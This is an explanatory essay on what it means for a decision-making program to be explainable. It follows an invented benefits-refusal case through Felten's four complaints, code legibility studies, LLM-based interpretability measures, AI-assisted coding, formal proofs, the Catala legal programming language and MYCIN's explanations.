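# What it means for a program to be explainable to the people who read and contest it

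## What are people asking for when they ask for an explainable program?

A program is explainable to a person when someone can give them an account of it, or of one of its decisions, that serves their purpose. Much of the demand for explainable programs concerns decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a flat, a school place or a public benefit. Someone whom a program has turned down usually wants to know why, and often whether the refusal was right. The engineers who maintain the program and the courts and regulators who check it want to know other things, so a program can be explainable to its author and to nobody else.

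### Specifications, algorithms and code

In an invented example, a law grants a benefit to any household whose monthly income is below 1,200 euros plus 300 euros per child, and a child's wages do not count as income. Ana has two children and earns 1,700 euros a month. Her son earns 150. Her limit is 1,200 + 2 × 300 = 1,800 euros, and her household income under the law is 1,700, so she qualifies. But the benefits office's program adds up all the incomes in the household, gets 1,850, and refuses her.

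The law is the specification here, the statement of what the program is supposed to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Philosophy of Computer Science* uses the philosopher Raymond Turner's test that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over the thing it specifies. If the program and the law disagree, the program has to change, whereas people would correct a mere description that didn't match the program.

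An algorithm has no agreed exact definition, but it is roughly a finite set of instructions for carrying out a task. The computer scientist Donald Knuth added that it must come to an end, that each step must be precise, and that a person with pencil and paper could in principle do every step. The office's algorithm adds the incomes, works out the limit and compares the two. Source code is the algorithm written in a programming language such as Python or Java. Trained programmers can read it, and other programs translate it into the instructions that a processor executes.

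Mistakes can enter at any of these stages. In Ana's case, the programmer may have forgotten the clause on children's wages. Or the office may have left the clause out of its written instructions, in which case the code follows the instructions but is still wrong under the law.

The office's program is a rule program, meaning that a person or an AI wrote out its decision rules as instructions. A learned model derives its decision rule from examples, without anyone writing it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of a spam filter. Its developers start with emails that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam", the system fits a mapping from an email's features to a label, and it then applies that mapping to new emails.

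The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction to decide what it covers, but the two distinctions don't quite match. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission excludes programs that run on fixed rules written by people, yet it counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, although people built them by encoding what doctors know. It also excludes very simple predictors that only average past data. For explanation, the origin of the rule matters more than the legal label, because someone can compare the text of a rule program with its specification line by line, and a learned model has no such text.

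### Three words without fixed meanings

"Explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent" are harder to define. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, list 17 terms, including these three, that writers on AI often use interchangeably. They also collect circular definitions such as "something is explainable when we can interpret it". Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found that some writers still distinguished interpretability from explainability while others treated them as the same thing.

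Authors who distinguish between "transparent", "explainable" and "interpretable" define the terms differently. In a draft by the US standards agency, NIST (2021), a system is transparent if its output is enough to judge whether it complies with requirements, explainable if people can easily understand its operations, and interpretable if they can use its output to make a meaningful decision. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) instead proposes calling a system transparent if people without technical training can understand its inner workings, and explainable if experts in the field can understand the reasons. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reserve "interpretable" for models whose designers made the logic explicit and small enough for a person to take in, and use "explainable AI" for methods applied to a finished model. A lender could truthfully say that a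 system is transparent under one of these definitions and that the same system is not transparent under another.

Explainability papers also rarely define formally what their explanations are meant to achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 of them from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that only 11% did. They used a language model to read the papers, and it agreed with them on 88% of 25 spot checks, so the figure is approximate, but it is low enough that the error hardly matters.

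There is more agreement that explainability depends on an audience. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field, but define explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, extend the idea from AI to software in general. They define an explanation as information that helps a member of a target group understand something in a given context and for a given goal, so the same information may stop being an explanation if the group or the goal changes.

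### Felten's four complaints

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) remarks that nearly everyone agrees explainable AI is important, but very few check what the others mean by it. The computer scientist Ed Felten addressed the same confusion by examining people's complaints in *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?* (2017), a blog post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He argues that human brains are opaque and prone to bias, whereas anyone with access to an algorithm can examine which inputs went into a decision and what happened to them at each step. People still say that they have had no explanation, and Felten finds four complaints behind this: confidentiality, complexity, unreasonableness and injustice.

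When the problem is confidentiality, somebody knows how the decision was made but will not explain it, citing a trade secret or security, or simply preferring not to. Felten blames institutions and law for this, not the algorithm. One reader objected in the comments that the algorithm can be partly to blame. If a bank reveals that it favours customers in green socks, everybody will wear them and the signal becomes worthless. That is a fair point about programs that predict behaviour from convenient signs, but it carries little weight for a benefit like Ana's, because the law already makes the criteria public.

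People complain of complexity when they have the whole algorithm in front of them and cannot make sense of it. Giving them access to every step does not solve this. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, note that any program on an ordinary computer could "explain" itself by printing the contents of its memory at every instruction. The printout would be accurate, but nobody could use it unless the program were trivial.

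To illustrate unreasonableness, Felten supposes that impeccable studies show a correlation between sock colour and loan default, even after controlling for other factors. A lender would then have statistical grounds for considering sock colour, but many people would still find it absurd. In Felten's view, the world is what lacks an explanation, because nobody knows why sock colour and default are correlated. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, similarly distinguish inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones.

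The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich was less willing to excuse the algorithm. He replied to Felten that designers often choose a model's inputs because they are easy to measure, and that one purpose of an explanation is to show which regularities the model has picked up, so that people can judge whether a cause lies behind them. That seems right, because a rule based on sock colour may fail when fashions change, and a person who calls it unreasonable may be pointing to a real weakness in the program.

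Finally, people who complain of injustice understand how the program works but think it is unfair or wrong. They want a justification, which is different from an account of what caused the result.

### Can one always answer a what-if question?

Felten argues in the Princeton CITP post that complexity does less harm than people fear. He says that however complex an algorithm is, it will always be possible to ask what it would have decided if the person had been a year older, had earned 1,000 dollars more, or had one fewer conviction. Complexity can therefore get in the way of "big-picture understanding", but it doesn't prevent people from finding out which factors might have changed a particular person's outcome.

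One reader disagreed, arguing that in some systems a small change in the inputs produces a large and unpredictable change in the output, so you can't infer the results for an extra 501, 1,001 and 1,501 dollars of income from those for 500, 1,000 and 1,500. This worry has some basis in learned models. Sheh and Monteath point to image-recognition systems that researchers have tricked into arbitrary results with minor changes to the picture. They also warn that when the boundary between two decisions is very complex, the answer to "how far would this input have to move?" can be too.

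Felten's claim is true of any program that always returns the same output for the same input, because someone can change the input, run the program again and read the result. The person asking does need access to the version that made the decision, so confidentiality can prevent them from getting an answer even when complexity doesn't. But the answer holds only for the exact input tried. A lender's model might refuse an applicant, accept her if her income were 1,000 dollars higher, and refuse her again if it were 1,001 dollars higher. It would then be correct to tell her "An extra 1,000 dollars would have got you the loan", but almost anyone who heard this would wrongly conclude that a higher income helps. People hear a what-if answer as evidence of a pattern, and an erratic program may have no pattern that they could use. Trying every combination of inputs isn't feasible either, since even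 30 yes-or-no inputs allow more than a billion.

So the reader's objection works against how Felten uses his claim, but only for programs that behave erratically. The program that refused Ana doesn't behave erratically. When her own pay is 1,700 euros, it grants the benefit if her son earns less than 100 euros and refuses it otherwise. Someone could discover this by asking a few what-if questions. Researchers call statements built from the answers counterfactual explanations. It is a separate question whether the ones a refused applicant typically gets would show her that anything was wrong.

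### A wrong sum

Of the four complaints, complexity does not fit Ana's case, because the program does only an addition and a comparison, and she could follow both. Unreasonableness does not fit either, because the program does not rely on any odd statistical fact about the world. Confidentiality fits if the office refuses to show her how it reached its figure. But the office might be just as secretive towards applicants it had refused correctly, so secrecy is at most a second problem for her.

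A plain coding error fits none of Felten's four categories. Injustice comes closest, since it includes algorithms that nobody can reconcile with the law, but Felten has in mind people who understand how an algorithm works and dispute its design. If a benefits program counts a child's wages because the programmer forgot a clause, the mistake needs correcting, and nobody at the benefits office has to defend it as a design choice.

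Before he lists the complaints, Felten deliberately sets aside any algorithm that "a well-informed analyst can understand" and can see to be producing wrong answers. He says this is a problem, but not one of explainability. He has a point, because a wrong sum needs correcting whether or not anyone understands why it is wrong. People can also have good grounds for relying on an algorithm they do not understand. When a reader, Peter Leppik, proposed validation as a further category, Felten replied that statistics can sometimes estimate an algorithm's error rate well enough to justify confidence in it. Designers can also build an algorithm that shuts itself down, or switches to a simpler method, when its error rate starts to climb.

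The argument's weak point is that it assumes a well-informed analyst. A person who understands the algorithm and can see that its answers are wrong already has the explanation. Ana has only a refusal, and an error rate would not help her. Suppose the program's only mistake is to count a child's wages, which puts one household in 200 over the limit. The program is then right 99.5% of the time, which might well satisfy the office, but it is wrong about every household in Ana's position. To calculate the 99.5%, somebody would also have to work out the correct answer for a sample of households from the law itself.

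A tester who tried a household with a working child and did the sum by hand would find the error without reading any code, but the tester would have to think of that household. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs "but never to show ...", because testers can try only a finite part of the possible inputs. When a test fails, someone still has to find out what caused the failure, which means explaining it.

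If Ana knows the law, she can discover the error without an explanation by doing the sum herself and seeing that 1,700 is less than 1,800. But she cannot say where the program went wrong, and the office can reply that its computer found 1,850. A single line, "income counted: 1,700 + 150 = 1,850", would settle the argument once someone compared it with the clause on children's wages. Ana's case is also about as easy as such cases get. If the law were long and intricate, or the program were a learned model with no written rule to recompute, few applicants could check the result by hand, and an account of the decision may be the only thing that would make them suspect a mistake.

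People who work with explanations do not generally share Felten's exclusion. ISO/IEC list finding and fixing bugs as one purpose of explainability for developers. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 52.9% had wanted explanations for debugging and 8.8% for complying with regulations. The sample is small and consists of people who use explanation tools, not people whom a program has refused. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a workshop of 33 engineers, designers, lawyers and policymakers. One definition proposed there was that explainability lets people verify whether a model "satisfies its intended purpose", a check that Ana's program fails.

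As Felten says, being wrong and being unexplained are separate faults, and a program can have either one alone. But a person affected by an error may still have a complaint about explainability. Felten left his list open to additions, and Ana's case adds one: she cannot tell from her refusal whether the office applied the law.

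## Why can a machine run a program that people cannot follow?

If the benefits office gave Ana its source code, she might still not learn whether the office had applied the law. A computer can run a program as long as the programming language defines what every instruction does. It adds two numbers in the same way whether they are wages or shoe sizes. Names and comments don't affect the result. Python drops the comments before it runs a program, and a variable works equally well named `counted_income` or `O`. But people rely heavily on names and comments to work out what a program is for.

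### One rule written twice

Here is the rule from Ana's case in Python, for amounts in whole euros. The program takes a list of the people in the household, with each person's income and whether they are a child.

```python
def qualifies(household):
    limit = 1200
    counted_income = 0
    for income, is_child in household:
        if is_child:
            limit += 300      # a child's wages do not count
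        else:
            counted_income += income
    return counted_income < limit
```

The program goes through the household one person at a time. For a child it raises the limit by 300 euros and ignores any wages, and for an adult it adds the income to the total. It then answers "true" if the total is below the limit. The following program gives the same answer for every household:

```python
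def l(I):
    O=~1199
    for i,o in I:O+=(i,-300)[o]
    return abs(O)!=O
```

`~1199` is a roundabout way of writing −1,200. The program adds each adult's income to that number and subtracts 300 for each child, so the result is the counted income minus the limit. Only a negative number differs from its absolute value, so the last line returns "true" exactly when the income is below the limit. For Ana's household, the plain program compares 1,700 with 1,800 and the obfuscated one computes −100, so both grant the benefit.

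These programs give the same answer for every household, yet most people would find only the first one legible. Legibility therefore depends on how a program is written and who is reading it, rather than on what the program does.

The difference matters most when someone has to find a mistake. A programmer could make the obfuscated program count children's wages, as the office's program does, by adding a single letter, writing `(i,i-300)` instead of `(i,-300)`. In the plain program, the same mistake would be a line adding a child's income to `counted_income`, right next to a comment that children's wages do not count.

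### What readers need besides the code

Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, asked five programmers to read four methods (named blocks of code that each do one job) from real Java software. Four of the five gave up on the hardest method after about five minutes. All five complained that it had no comments, and some disliked its misleading names, its many inputs and the untidy code around it. Programmers who knew the database language SQL and its dialects found another method easy, but one who did not know them took longer.

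Good names don't make up for missing background knowledge. Scalabrino and colleagues give the example of four short lines of code, with clear names, that fetch a web cookie and attach it to a request. A programmer who has never used that library can read every word and still not know whether fetching the cookie might fail.

Readers also need to know why a program does what it does, which is often unclear from the code. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) examines programs from FunSearch, a system in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic score selects the best ones. These programs place items into bins as the items arrive, with the aim of using as few bins as possible. FunSearch's developers had written that its programs "tend to be interpretable".

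One of these programs is a list of eleven conditions on how much room an item would leave in a bin. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow each line and, with some patience, work out that the program never leaves between 7 and 21 units of room. The reason, according to Herrmann and Pallez, is that all the items in this problem have a size of at least 20, so a bin with less room than that can't take another item, and it is wasteful to leave much space in such a bin. The code doesn't include this minimum size, and it contains ten lines that never affect the result.

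Another FunSearch program is only a few lines long, but one line changes each bin's score by subtracting the score of the bin next to it. Herrmann and Pallez, who are specialists, could not tell from the code what this achieved and needed several sets of experiments to find out. They then wrote a simpler rule with two adjustable numbers that performed better. Good performance therefore didn't require obscure code, at least on this problem.

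### Three senses of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three things people might mean when they call a learned model "transparent". A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from input to prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, each fitted number and each calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning method, for example whether someone can prove that training will always reach a single solution.

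The plain version of Ana's rule is simulatable and decomposable. Algorithmic transparency doesn't apply to the rule, because nobody trained it on data. The nearest equivalent would be a record of how the programmers got from the law to the code.

A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, is a less clear case. Suppose a lender's tree asks every applicant eight questions, and each answer determines the next question. The tree contains 255 questions and 256 possible endings. Anyone can follow one applicant through it in eight steps, but hardly anyone could keep all 256 endings in mind and predict what the tree does in general. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction.

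A decision tree is decomposable if its questions are about things like income or age, rather than a score that nobody can interpret. The usual learning methods pick one question at a time, which is easy to describe but may miss the best tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which uses Lipton's categories, limits the depth of ordinary trees to keep them simulatable and tests a method that searches for provably minimal trees.

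A neural network multiplies its inputs by fitted numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through several layers. Each step is simple arithmetic, but a person doing one multiplication every ten seconds, day and night, would need almost four months to do a million. A single weight in a large network also rarely means anything by itself. According to Lipton, nobody can guarantee in advance that the training methods of modern networks will work on a new problem.

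Lipton argues, however, that unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A network with three inputs, two units in the middle and one output, for example, has only eleven fitted numbers. If a lender says it uses decision trees because they are interpretable, it is reasonable to ask how big they are.

Lipton also warns that parts that look easy to understand can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immune systems. Someone who saw only a positive weight might conclude that vaccines cause flu.

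### Can software measure how understandable code is?

Programmers have long used automatic measures of code quality, such as the length of lines or the number of branches. Scalabrino and colleagues tested whether 121 measures, covering the code, its documentation and the reader's experience, could show whether people understand code. They gave 63 people, mostly computer science students but including 13 professional developers, up to eight Java methods each from a set of 50. Participants who said they understood a method had to answer three questions about it with the code hidden. The study produced 444 evaluations.

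None of the measures predicted understanding well on its own. The strongest correlations with any measure of understanding were about 0.16 in size, where 1 is perfect, and most of the measures had no meaningful correlation. Combining several measures gave better predictions, but they were still off by about one question out of three. Understanding also varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person, which is a reason to doubt that any score based on the code alone could work well.

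The data also show how unreliable the feeling of understanding is. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025) reused 440 of these evaluations. Participants said they understood the method in 304 of them, but answered all three questions correctly in only 77. That is a strict standard, since one question might be about what an abbreviation means. But even with a pass mark of two correct answers, participants were wrong about having understood in 89 of the 304.

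De Silva and colleagues then repeated the prediction task with newer methods, including two large language models, and added a second set of data. The methods still often did no better than simple guessing at predicting how understandable a single piece of code was. They were much better at predicting which of two pieces people would find easier, and beat guessing in 96.8% of the set-ups when the target was the average reader, but they were less reliable for individual readers. Most of the added data were students' ratings of how readable short snippets looked, which isn't the same as understanding them. A tool like this might help a benefits office choose between two drafts of a program, but it wouldn't be a good basis for certifying either one as understandable.

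### Do people do better with a model they can see?

Even if people understand a model, they may not make better use of it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount, such as $350,000 per bathroom or $1,000 per square foot, and added the results.

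The first experiment had 1,250 participants. About 1,000 of them saw a model with either two or eight features, and saw either the amounts or only the prediction. The other 250 or so had no model. The researchers chose apartments for which the models' rounded predictions agreed, so that in almost every case only the presentation differed. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

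People who saw the inner workings of the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. In Lipton's terms, they could simulate it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, although everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see this calculation corrected the error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high gave the same result.

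Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing the model made people worse at catching its mistakes because the numbers distracted them from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the calculation again did worse without the warning, but there was no significant difference between the groups when the warning was shown. This fits the distraction theory, though the early estimates in the third experiment may also have helped by giving people a different starting point.

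These results come from laypeople, a single kind of model and a low-stakes task, but they count against the assumption that showing people the calculation will make them notice errors. The researchers themselves, however, used the visible calculation to find the error. They looked at the weight on bathrooms, realised that the model would go wrong for an apartment with too many of them, and invented such an apartment. A visible calculation can help someone who deliberately searches a model for weaknesses, even if it doesn't help someone who glances at it while doing another job.

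### Programs that language models explain and rebuild

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed a measure called LINT, which works as follows:

1. A language model receives a program and describes it in ordinary language. Its instructions forbid programming jargon and line-by-line descriptions.
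2. Another copy of the language model checks the description for jargon. If it finds any, the first one has to write a new description.
3. A further copy receives only the description and an account of the programming language, and tries to rebuild the program. It gets five attempts.
4. The researchers run the original and the rebuilt programs and score how similarly they behave, from 0 to 1. The best of the five attempts counts.

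E(p) is the description of program p, R(E(p)) is the program rebuilt from that description, and B measures how similarly two programs behave. The score for a set of programs is the average of B(p, R(E(p))) over the set.

Bashir and colleagues first tried this with GPT-4 on ten simple C programming tasks, such as calculating factorials and sorting. Plainly written programs all scored 1, while programs for the same tasks that had won prizes in a contest for unreadable code all scored 0. The researchers then took 20 computer-generated programs for playing a strategy game and added lines that didn't change how they played. The rebuilt programs chose the same action as the originals about 94% of the time with no added lines, 87% with 10 and 73% with 23. A 73% match is no better than that between an original and another program picked at random from the same set.

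So the score responds to obfuscation, but no people took part in these tests. Bashir and colleagues assumed that obfuscated programs are harder for people to understand, which is surely right for the contest winners. They acknowledge that a language model may have more knowledge than the program's intended readers. A later model might well decode the programs that GPT-4 could not. Those programs' scores would then rise, although people would still find them just as hard to read.

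The model that rebuilds the program may also rely on what it already knows. If the description mentions "all the ways to select some of the items", a language model can write a standard program for that without needing the rest of the description. When Bashir and colleagues tested the game programs without any description, the rebuilt programs were much less similar to the originals. This is good evidence that the descriptions mattered for the games, but it doesn't show whether they matter for textbook tasks like factorials.

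*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of shortcut in a related test. The researchers asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as the profession a classifier would assign to a biography, with and without explanations of the classifier. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a language model that always gave the correct category would have scored 0.5. On several datasets the language models scored above 0.7 without explanations or examples, and explanations usually added little. When the researchers hid the names of the categories, the most successful explanation was one that revealed those names.

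Language models can sometimes stand in for people. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) gave people and a language model the same odd-one-out task to test how easily they could recognise what a feature inside a neural network responds to. Their scores for 56 features had a correlation of 0.85, but nobody has yet reported such a comparison for LINT.

Other researchers evaluate programs without human readers. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes scoring programs by the time and memory they need to run. These scores may reflect a program's size, but the two versions of Ana's rule would probably score about the same.

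LINT would test human understanding if a person wrote the explanation. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) mentions teaching experiments in which students explain a piece of code in their own words and a language model then tries to rebuild the code from the explanation. If it succeeds, that is some evidence that the student understood the code. In LINT, a language model also writes the explanation, so success shows that the program can be explained, but not whether any particular person would understand it.

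### Code that an AI wrote

Until recently, one could usually assume that at least the author of a rule program had understood it, but that assumption is no longer safe when an AI writes the code. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short Java method alone and produce another with an AI chat assistant. For a third task, the participants only read the description. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked the participants to find them.

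| Code | Errors found | Average time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with the AI assistant | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The assistant cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15. For tasks this small, that seems to outweigh an extra half-minute of searching and slightly fewer errors found. But some participants expected the gap to grow with larger programs, and those who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task understood less. The assistant was also a fairly small model used through a chat window, so participants still had to put the code in place themselves.

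Coding agents edit and run a program's files on their own, which leaves people with less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), students who had built a website with an agent scored about 0.59 out of 1 at recognising their own code, while students who had used a chatbot scored 0.96. On questions about what parts of the code were for, the scores were 0.63 and 0.86. These students seem to have had a fair idea of how much they understood, unlike many of the people in Scalabrino and colleagues' experiment.

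Working code is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it used to be. Qiao and colleagues asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar web application, first without the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot they worked faster and passed more tests, but they understood the application no better. Students who repeatedly went back to inspect the code after writing some understood more. With so few students, and everyone using Copilot second, the study can't show that inspecting the code caused the better understanding.

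Most developers seem aware of the problem. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 19 of 20 interviewees said they tried to understand an unfamiliar task before handing it to an AI. One interviewee, however, had used AI to build a project with technology they didn't know, and could check what the program did but not the code itself. A benefits office could easily end up in this position. The AI might write a legible program, with sensible names and helpful comments, that nobody in the office had read.

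### Proofs instead of reading

If nobody is going to read the code, the office can test it, but tests cover only the households that someone thinks of. A mathematical proof can cover every possible household. To produce one, someone first states the specification precisely in logic. A person or an AI then uses the defined meaning of each instruction to prove that the program satisfies the specification. A proof checker, such as Lean's, verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic. The people who rely on the result don't need to follow the program or the proof.

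The obfuscated version of Ana's rule is short enough to show how this works. The statement to prove is that, however many people the program has processed, its running total `O` equals

counted income − (1,200 + 300 × number of children).

Before the program reaches the first person, the counted income and the number of children are both zero, and `O` is −1,200, so the statement is true. If the next person is an adult, `O` and the formula both go up by that person's income. If the next person is a child, both go down by 300. The statement therefore stays true for a household of any size. Since the last line returns "true" exactly when `O` is negative, the program grants the benefit exactly when the counted income is below the limit.

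Anyone who trusts this proof can rely on the obfuscated program without being able to read it, but they still have to read the specification. Suppose the office had forgotten the clause on children's wages and defined income in the specification as the sum of everyone's earnings. The faulty program would then have a valid proof of correctness, and it would still refuse Ana. The checker can only compare the program with the specification, so someone who knows the law has to decide whether the specification matches the law.

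People also need to know how much the specification covers. A proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that it calculates the right limit, and a proof about the program doesn't show that its inputs are right. If the office's records listed Ana's son as an adult, a correct program would count his wages and refuse her.

It is often unclear what a learned model's specification should be. Lenders train models because nobody can write down a formula for who will repay a loan. But they can specify narrower properties, such as that a higher income should never turn an acceptance into a refusal. Proving that a model has this property would rule out erratic behaviour like that of the lender's model described earlier, but it wouldn't show that the model was right to refuse an applicant at her present income.

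The specification for Ana's benefit is one line long, and a lawyer could check it in a minute. But one for a whole benefits law might run to hundreds of pages of logical notation, which the people who know the law best may be unable to read. This is one reason some researchers have designed programming languages specifically for legal rules.

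## Can a program that decides about people be written so that they can read it?

Programming languages for legal rules draw on an older proposal about all programs. In the 1980s, Knuth's *Literate Programming* urged programmers to concentrate on "explaining to human beings what we want a computer to do". In his system, WEB, a programmer writes one file of short numbered sections, most of which contain commentary followed by code. A tool named weave turns the file into a document for people, and another named tangle extracts the code and puts it in the order the machine needs.

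Programmers can then explain things in whatever order suits the reader. Knuth's example program prints the first thousand prime numbers, but he doesn't define prime numbers until section 13, because the plan of the program and the layout of the pages don't depend on that definition.

Weave and tangle work from the same file, so readers see the code that runs. But neither tool can check the commentary. A programmer could write "a child's wages do not count" above a line that counts them, and tangle would discard the sentence and keep the line. Knuth's evidence for his method is his own experience, and he advises readers to discount his enthusiasm.

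### Code beside the statute

A benefits office already has a statute that lays down what its program should do. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) puts the statute where Knuth put the commentary. A file in the Catala programming language contains the text of the statute, with the code for each paragraph directly after it. A lawyer and a programmer are supposed to write the file together. In French agencies, according to Merigoux and colleagues, lawyers usually write a specification in ordinary language instead, and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute. In one administration, the programmers had to spend hours on the phone asking the lawyers what the specification meant.

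Laws also put their rules in an awkward order for programmers. Section 121 of the US tax code, for example, lets people who sell their home keep up to $250,000 of the gain untaxed, and a later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples. In most languages, a programmer would have to change the code for the earlier paragraph, so that code would no longer match the paragraph's text. In Catala, the programmer writes separate code for the later paragraph and marks it as an exception to the earlier definition.

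Here is Ana's rule in simplified Catala. A real file would also declare all the data it uses, and its syntax would be stricter.

```
Article 1. A household's income is the total income of its members.

    definition counted_income of person equals
      income of person

Article 2. A child's wages do not count as income.

    exception definition counted_income of person
      under condition person is a child
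      consequence equals €0

Article 3. A household receives the benefit if its monthly income
is below €1,200 plus €300 for each child.

    rule qualifies under condition
      total counted_income < €1,200 + €300 * number_of_children
      consequence fulfilled
```

Merigoux and colleagues write a definition and its exceptions as ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | c :- v⟩, where each e is an exception, c is the condition for the general rule and v is its value. The program tries the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, it uses that exception's value. If none applies and c is true, it uses v. If two or more apply, it stops with an error, because the law as coded gives more than one answer.

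Ana's son earns 150 euros, so his counted income is ⟨0 | true :- 150⟩, which evaluates to 0. No exception applies to Ana, so her counted income is 1,700. The total is below her limit of 1,800, so she gets the benefit.

If the programmer had forgotten the clause on children's wages, Article 2 would appear in the Catala file with no code under it, and a lawyer who had never programmed could notice that. In an ordinary Python program, the same omission would leave no visible gap, so only a reader who already knew about the clause could notice it. The computer wouldn't detect the gap in the Catala file, and the program would go on refusing Ana. But if the programmer wrote the code for Article 2 and left out the word "exception", two definitions would apply to Ana's son with neither taking priority, and the program would stop.

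Merigoux and colleagues found a real mistake like Ana's when they wrote the French family benefits in Catala. Their program agreed with the official online simulator on all the test cases they could compare. They then read the simulator's source code, which belongs to the open-source project OpenFisca, and saw that it had missed an exception to an income cap, which doesn't apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories. OpenFisca's developers corrected the code once they knew.

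A gap is only visible if the clause is in the file, though, and some clauses are easy to leave out. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, studied the Korean rules on which companies count as small or medium-sized, a status that brings tax and other advantages. New size limits took effect in 2015, but a transitional clause in the amendment's closing provisions, outside the main text, let companies keep their old status until 31 March 2018. Bae wrote the rules as a program and compared its answers with the status that listed companies stated in their annual reports. For 2015 to 2017, the program agreed with the companies 83–86% of the time without the transitional clause, and 89–90% of the time with the clause and a related limit on grace periods. A Catala file that held only the main text would look complete but misclassify some of these companies.

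### Could law students read it?

Merigoux and colleagues tried Catala on 18 graduate law students in Paris, none of whom had programmed before. After a 45-minute introduction to the project and to the first paragraph of section 121, the students spent ten minutes reading the code for that paragraph. They then had 15 minutes to question Catala's designers. The researchers had deliberately put an error in the code, a reversed comparison.

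When asked at the end, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. Two of the seven had spotted the error. The researchers call this very encouraging, but five people were ready to vouch for a faulty program. However, the students were reading a foreign tax law in a language they had first seen that afternoon, and most of the group didn't claim they could certify the code. The researchers say the test lacks the rigour of a scientific study, and the students' teacher was a friend of the project.

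The test shows how useful a quick review by a newcomer is, whereas Catala's designers expect lawyers to work with the programmer from the start. This approach is slow. Four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers covered about 15% of section 121. According to Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026), the project has since completed two proofs of concept with France's family benefits fund and its tax authority.

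Even a good result with lawyers wouldn't show that Ana could read the file. But she might not need to read all of it if the program could show her the lines that decided her case.

### Programs that report their own reasoning

In the 1970s, researchers built programs whose rules people could read. MYCIN, a rule-based program from Stanford, advised doctors on bacterial infections and antibiotics. Its explanations started as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe, one of its developers, had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that doctors could use the same display if it were in English.

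When MYCIN asked a question, a doctor could type "why" to see the rule it was trying to apply and the conclusion that rule would support. Typing "why" again showed the larger goal that the conclusion served. The doctor could also type "how" to see which rules had led to a conclusion. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected both experts and laypeople to accept such programs more readily if the programs could explain their actions.

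If Ana asked a benefits program with the same commands how it had arrived at an income of 1,850 euros, it would show her a rule that adds up everyone's earnings. She or an adviser could then compare that rule with Article 2.

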